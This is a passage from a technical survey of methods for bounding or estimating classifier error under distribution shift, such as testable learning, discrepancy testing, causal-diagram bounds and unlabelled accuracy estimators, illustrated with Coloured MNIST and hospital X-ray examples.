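2. Mark every input that some line within 1° of the learned one would label differently. These inputs form thin wedges along the learned line.
3. Measure the share of new inputs that fall inside the wedges. Accept if it is small enough, and otherwise reject.

The true line is within 1° of the learned one, so the two can disagree only inside the wedges. The error is therefore at most the share of new inputs in the wedges, whatever their distribution, which gives soundness. Unshifted inputs are Gaussian, so they are equally likely to lie in any direction. The wedges cover 4° out of 360° and so contain about 1.1% of these inputs. With a limit of 2% and enough data, the learner will accept them, which gives completeness.

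If 30% of the new inputs lie in the wedges, the learner rejects because it has no proof that the learned line is accurate, although the line may classify all of those inputs correctly.

The uncertain region grows with the number of inputs. For $d$ inputs and a small angle $\beta$ in radians, it contains a fraction of roughly $0.8\sqrt{d}\,\beta$ of the Gaussian distribution. With 100 inputs and an angle of 1°, that is about 14%, so the learner needs more training data to find a more precise boundary.

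The method fails when the boundary is far from the centre. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and the boundary is ten standard deviations from the centre. Practically every training example then has the same label, so the learner can't tell which direction the boundary lies in. This makes the label uncertain for every input at least ten standard deviations from the centre. About half of all Gaussian inputs are that far away, so the learner would reject even unshifted data.

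Klivans and colleagues solve this by treating separately the case where a large training sample contains only one label. The classifier then always predicts that label, and the learner checks that few of the new inputs lie far from the centre in any direction. It does this by comparing their *moments*, the averages of powers and products of the inputs, with those of the Gaussian. For example, the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable is 3. If the new inputs match this in a given direction, at most $3/5^4$, or about 0.5%, of them can be more than five units from the centre in that direction.

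### Matching moments

Checking moments also gives a general method for more complicated classifiers. The learner checks that all moments of the new inputs up to some degree match those of the training distribution, fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are therefore close on any new inputs with the same moments.

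To apply this to a classifier, one needs a polynomial that is never above it and another that is never below it, with a small average squared gap between them. The classifier then lies between two polynomials that stay close together in the new environment. The number of moments to check depends on the degree required. With 100 inputs, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four.

The table gives some of the running times that Klivans and colleagues prove. "Realisable" means that one function in the class labels both environments perfectly, and "agnostic" means that there may be no such function. An isotropic log-concave distribution has a single peak and the same spread in every direction, as a standard Gaussian does. A tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted.

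| Function class | Training inputs | Setting | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the centre | Isotropic log-concave | Agnostic | polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| All half-spaces | Gaussian | Realisable | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| All half-spaces | Gaussian or random bits | Agnostic | $d^{\tilde{O}(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Overlap of $\ell$ half-spaces | Gaussian or random bits | Agnostic | $d^{\tilde{O}(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
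| Decision trees of size $s$ | Random bits | Agnostic | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

With 100 inputs and an error tolerance of 10%, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third gives $10^{200}$, ignoring constants.

For some classes, no efficient test exists. A function of several bits is *monotone* if switching an input from off to on never changes the answer from yes to no. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that meets both conditions for monotone functions, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at most 0.1, needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples once $d$ is large. That is about a trillion examples for $d = 1{,}000$ inputs. Ordinary learning of the same functions takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so the increase comes from requiring a proof.

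*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives a small case in which certifying a learner's error takes far more examples than learning does, even without a distribution shift. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and all but 1,000 have the same label. If every input is equally likely, a learner that repeats the label of a single example will have an expected error on the order of 0.1%. Certifying that error means ruling out a distribution that favours the 1,000 exceptions, which takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled examples.

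### When the labelling rule changes

Completeness requires the learner to accept whenever the inputs look the same, even if their labels have changed. In a version of Coloured MNIST without the digits, each image is just a red or green square. Half the squares are red in both the training environment and the new one, but the colour matches the label 90% of the time in training and only 10% in the new environment. The unlabelled images are the same in both, so a complete learner has to accept, even though the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label from the colour falls from 90% to 10%.

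This doesn't contradict soundness, because in the agnostic setting the error bound includes the term

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \text{err}_{\text{new}}(f)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of classifiers under consideration. If one classifier does well in both environments, $\lambda$ is small. With the coloured squares, every rule's two errors add up to 100%, so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound promises nothing.

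Klivans and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no learner can avoid a term proportional to $\lambda$. They compare two new environments with the same inputs as in training, one with the training labels and one with every label reversed. The learner receives identical data in both cases, so it must behave identically. Completeness requires it to accept in the first case, so it must also accept in the second. They call the reversal contrived, since the training data are no use for predicting the new labels. But milder versions occur in practice, for example when two hospitals have different guidelines for calling an X-ray abnormal.

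Adding the digits back makes the shift detectable. In the original Coloured MNIST, the colour agrees with the label suggested by the digit's shape in 67.5% of the pooled training images but only 30% of the test images. A tester can measure both percentages without labels. Some changes in a shortcut can therefore be detected from the inputs alone, but only if the inputs also contain another clue to the label.

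Even then, $\lambda$ can make the bound useless. The general moment-matching theorem guarantees an error of at most $32\lambda + \epsilon$, which exceeds 100% when $\lambda$ is above about 0.03. On Coloured MNIST, the shape rule's error is 25% in each environment, so $\lambda$ is 0.5.

A tester also can't generally estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new environment, according to Stavropoulos (2026) in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a bound, with estimators, that covers changes in both the inputs and the labelling rule. The coloured squares example implies that any estimator of the change in the labelling rule needs labels from the new environment or an assumption about them.

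### Discrepancy testing

An older bound separates what a tester can measure from what has to be assumed. Let $h$ be the trained classifier and $f$ the one that achieves $\lambda$. In the new environment, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $f$ or where $f$ is wrong. In training, $h$ and $f$ disagree at most as often as their two errors added together. The *discrepancy* is the largest possible increase in disagreement with $h$:

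$$\text{disc}_h = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big(\Pr_{\text{new}}[h(x) \neq f(x)] - \Pr_{\text{train}}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\Big).$$

Putting these together gives

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + \text{disc}_h + \lambda.$$

If the training error is 5%, the discrepancy 3% and $\lambda$ 2%, the error in the new environment is at most 10%. The discrepancy can be calculated without labels, but this seems to require searching through every classifier in the class.

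*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) restricts the search to classifiers close to $h$. This is enough if training guarantees that the true rule is among them. When the true rule is an intersection of several half-spaces and the training inputs are Gaussian, a classifier with low error must have nearly the right boundary everywhere. The tester then only has to check that not too many new inputs lie close to the learned boundary, which takes polynomial time. A laboratory could do the computationally heavy training and leave this check to each hospital.

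Chandrasekaran and colleagues also fix a weakness in the definition of completeness. A learner that rejects every new hospital whose patients differ at all from those in training can still be complete, but it is no use to anyone who expects a shift. Their tests accept a wide class of other input distributions too, including some with several peaks or heavy tails. The researchers also reduce the error guarantee from a large multiple of $\lambda$ to nearly $\lambda$.

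### Rejecting single patients

A hospital might prefer a warning about particular X-rays to a single verdict on the whole set. An older framework called PQ learning provides this. The learner outputs a classifier and a selector, which may decline to classify an input. The selector rejects at most a share $\epsilon$ of the training inputs, and at most a share $\epsilon$ of all new inputs are both accepted and misclassified.

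Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two frameworks are equally hard if the training inputs can have any distribution. To turn a test of whole datasets into a selector, they divide the input space into regions and run the test on each. If the test accepts a region, they use its classifier there. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and new inputs, which they use to divide the region further. They stop dividing a region when the test accepts or when almost all the region's inputs come from one environment. The selector rejects regions that contain almost only new inputs.

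The equivalence also implies that an efficient test for half-spaces that worked for every training distribution would solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades. Assumptions about the training inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution, therefore seem necessary. One way around this is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues use such queries to learn half-spaces efficiently without assuming anything about the distribution of the training inputs or the new ones.

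Stavropoulos changes the training objective instead. He looks for a classifier $h$ that, for every $f$ in the class, disagrees with $f$ on the new inputs at most about as often as $f$ is wrong in training. This condition can be checked without new labels, and it removes the training error from the older bound. In the example above, the limit would fall from 10% to about 5% if the discrepancy stayed the same. The new objective is also provably hard to achieve. For half-spaces with Gaussian training inputs, any algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs about $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ steps. For $d = 100$ input dimensions and a tolerance of $\epsilon = 10\%$, that is $10^{20}$ steps, again ignoring constants.

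### Every environment within a fixed distance

Distributional robustness needs no data from the new environment. It assumes that the new distribution $Q$ of inputs and labels is within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$, and bounds

$$\max_{Q:\ D(P,Q) \le \rho} \text{err}_Q(h).$$

The simplest case uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under $P$ and $Q$. A mistake by the classifier is an event, so if the distance is at most $\rho$, the error can rise by at most $\rho$. A model with a 5% error in the training environment has an error of at most 15% in any environment within a distance of 0.1. Sinha and colleagues in 2018 and Weber and colleagues in 2022 developed certificates for other distances, such as how far the training examples must move to become the new ones.

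Such a bound holds for any kind of classifier, but it doesn't distinguish a stable feature from a shortcut. On Coloured MNIST, the total variation distance between the pooled training data and the test environment is 0.75. The colour rule is wrong 15% of the time in training, so its bound is 90%, which equals its test error. The shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both training and test, but its bound is 100%, so a tester who compared only the bounds would prefer the colour rule.

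Unlabelled data can refute the assumption that the new environment is within $\rho$, but cannot confirm it. If the input distributions are further apart than $\rho$, the full distributions must be too. But in the coloured squares example, the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, while the full distributions are 0.8 apart. Someone therefore has to choose $\rho$ from knowledge of the application, and a certificate for a small $\rho$ doesn't cover a reversed shortcut.

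### Bounds from a causal diagram

Unlike a distance between distributions, a causal diagram can show which relations may change. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from labelled data from several environments, a diagram of which variables influence which, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment. They search all causal models that fit the data and the diagram for the one in which a given classifier has the highest error. If every variable takes only a few values, the true maximum error is the tightest bound possible without further information.

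In one example, ten binary causes and a hidden factor determine the label. A measurement $W$ usually reveals the hidden factor, but the mechanism that produces $W$ may change. Another variable, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise.

| The classifier uses | Error in the two training environments | Error in one new environment | Worst error found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
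| The causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 49% | 90% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | about 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% and 5% | 4% | about 5% |

The best classifier relies on an effect of the label and uses none of its causes. Choosing only causal features would have been safe here but four times less accurate.

The last column also shows that, in practice, the search can miss the maximum error. In the worst environment that the equations allow, $W$ always gives the wrong value of the hidden factor, so the first classifier is wrong 100% of the time and the third can be wrong 10% of the time. The search, which trains neural networks by gradient descent, found lower values for both. The theorem applies to the exact solution with unlimited data, so a number from an incomplete search may be too low to serve as a bound.

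Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the search to Coloured MNIST, where only the mechanism for colour may change. The worst error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for GroupDRO, 65% for IRM and 25% for a greyscale model. If colour depends only on the label, a model's error changes linearly with how often colour and label match. By that calculation, the original IRM network, with errors of 29% in training and 33% at test, would have a worst error of only about 34%. The IRM model in this experiment must have relied on colour much more, probably because it was tuned differently.

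Their training method, causal robust optimisation, repeatedly finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it and retrains the classifier on all the data generated so far. On Coloured MNIST, the worst-case error fell to about 25%, the best possible, after three rounds. They say the comparison with the other methods isn't direct, because theirs uses the diagram, which shows that colour may change.

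A tester can check part of the diagram. It implies that some variables are independent given others, and conditional-independence tests on data from the training environments can sometimes show that this is false, though these tests have limits. But the list of mechanisms that stay the same is a claim about the new environment, so training data can't confirm it, and collecting more training data doesn't reduce the remaining uncertainty.

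### Estimates without a proof

These proofs may all be impractical for a large neural network, so researchers also try to estimate its accuracy from unlabelled data. One method is average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 90% of its labelled validation images, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all the validation images. ATC then uses 0.7 as its threshold. If only 80% of the images from a new hospital are above 0.7, ATC predicts an accuracy of 80% there.

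*Agreement on the line*, which Baek and colleagues described in 2022, compares the answers of many models. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, so measuring agreement takes no labels. On datasets with accuracy on the line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow almost the same line as accuracy. A tester can therefore estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy. For example, if agreement falls from 90% on familiar images to 82% on new ones for some pairs, and from 99% to 95% for others, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar images should score about 88% on new ones.

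Both methods can fail badly when models share a shortcut. In the reversed environment of Coloured MNIST, two models that use only colour agree on every image and misclassify about 90% of them.

No estimator can avoid this without assumptions, as Garg and colleagues also concluded in 2022. On the coloured squares, any estimator returns the same number whether the colour rule's true accuracy is 90% or 10%, so it must be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the two cases.

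Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators on 1,444 trained models and 29 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets in *ODP-Bench*. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows the four estimators with the best overall results. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer survives small changes to the image. COTT compares the model's predictions with the mix of labels in the validation data.

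| Dataset | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita, new cameras | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
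| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The estimators work well on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies used, but much less well on data from camera traps and hospitals. Agreement does best where Miller and colleagues found a precise line, as on the new ImageNet photographs, and badly on Camelyon17, where they found none. Ranking the models by ordinary validation accuracy would probably have worked about as well on the ImageNet photographs, but it isn't one of the ten methods tested.

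The last two datasets test models on a group for which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models often classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to such spurious correlations.

COTT probably has another problem here, because it would give a perfect model a poor score. Everyone in the CheXpert test group is ill, so a perfect model would predict illness every time, which is very different from the mix of labels in the validation data. Yu and colleagues checked whether having only one label was the cause by testing five estimators on single categories of PACS. They found no such failure, but they didn't include COTT in that test.

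A high rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy helps in choosing among many models, but a hospital with one model needs to know that model's accuracy. The estimates can be in the right order even if they are all 20 points too high.

The table below compares the methods by their assumptions. Only the first four give a bound, and each of those bounds depends on at least one assumption about the new environment that unlabelled data can't confirm.

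| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable learning with distribution shift | A simple function class, training inputs of a known type, and one rule that works in both environments (small $\lambda$) | Labelled training data, unlabelled new data | Error in this new environment, if the test accepts |
| Discrepancy testing | Small $\lambda$, and a class for which the search is feasible | Labelled training data, unlabelled new data | Error in this new environment, up to $\lambda$ |
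| Distributional robustness | The new distribution is within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution | Labelled training data | Worst error within that distance |
| Partial transportability | A correct causal diagram and list of mechanisms that may change | Labelled data from the training environments | Worst error among environments that fit the data and diagram |
| Agreement on the line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Many models, labelled training data, unlabelled new data | Nothing (estimate only) |
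| ATC | Confidence relates to accuracy as it did in training | Labelled validation data, unlabelled new data | Nothing (estimate only) |
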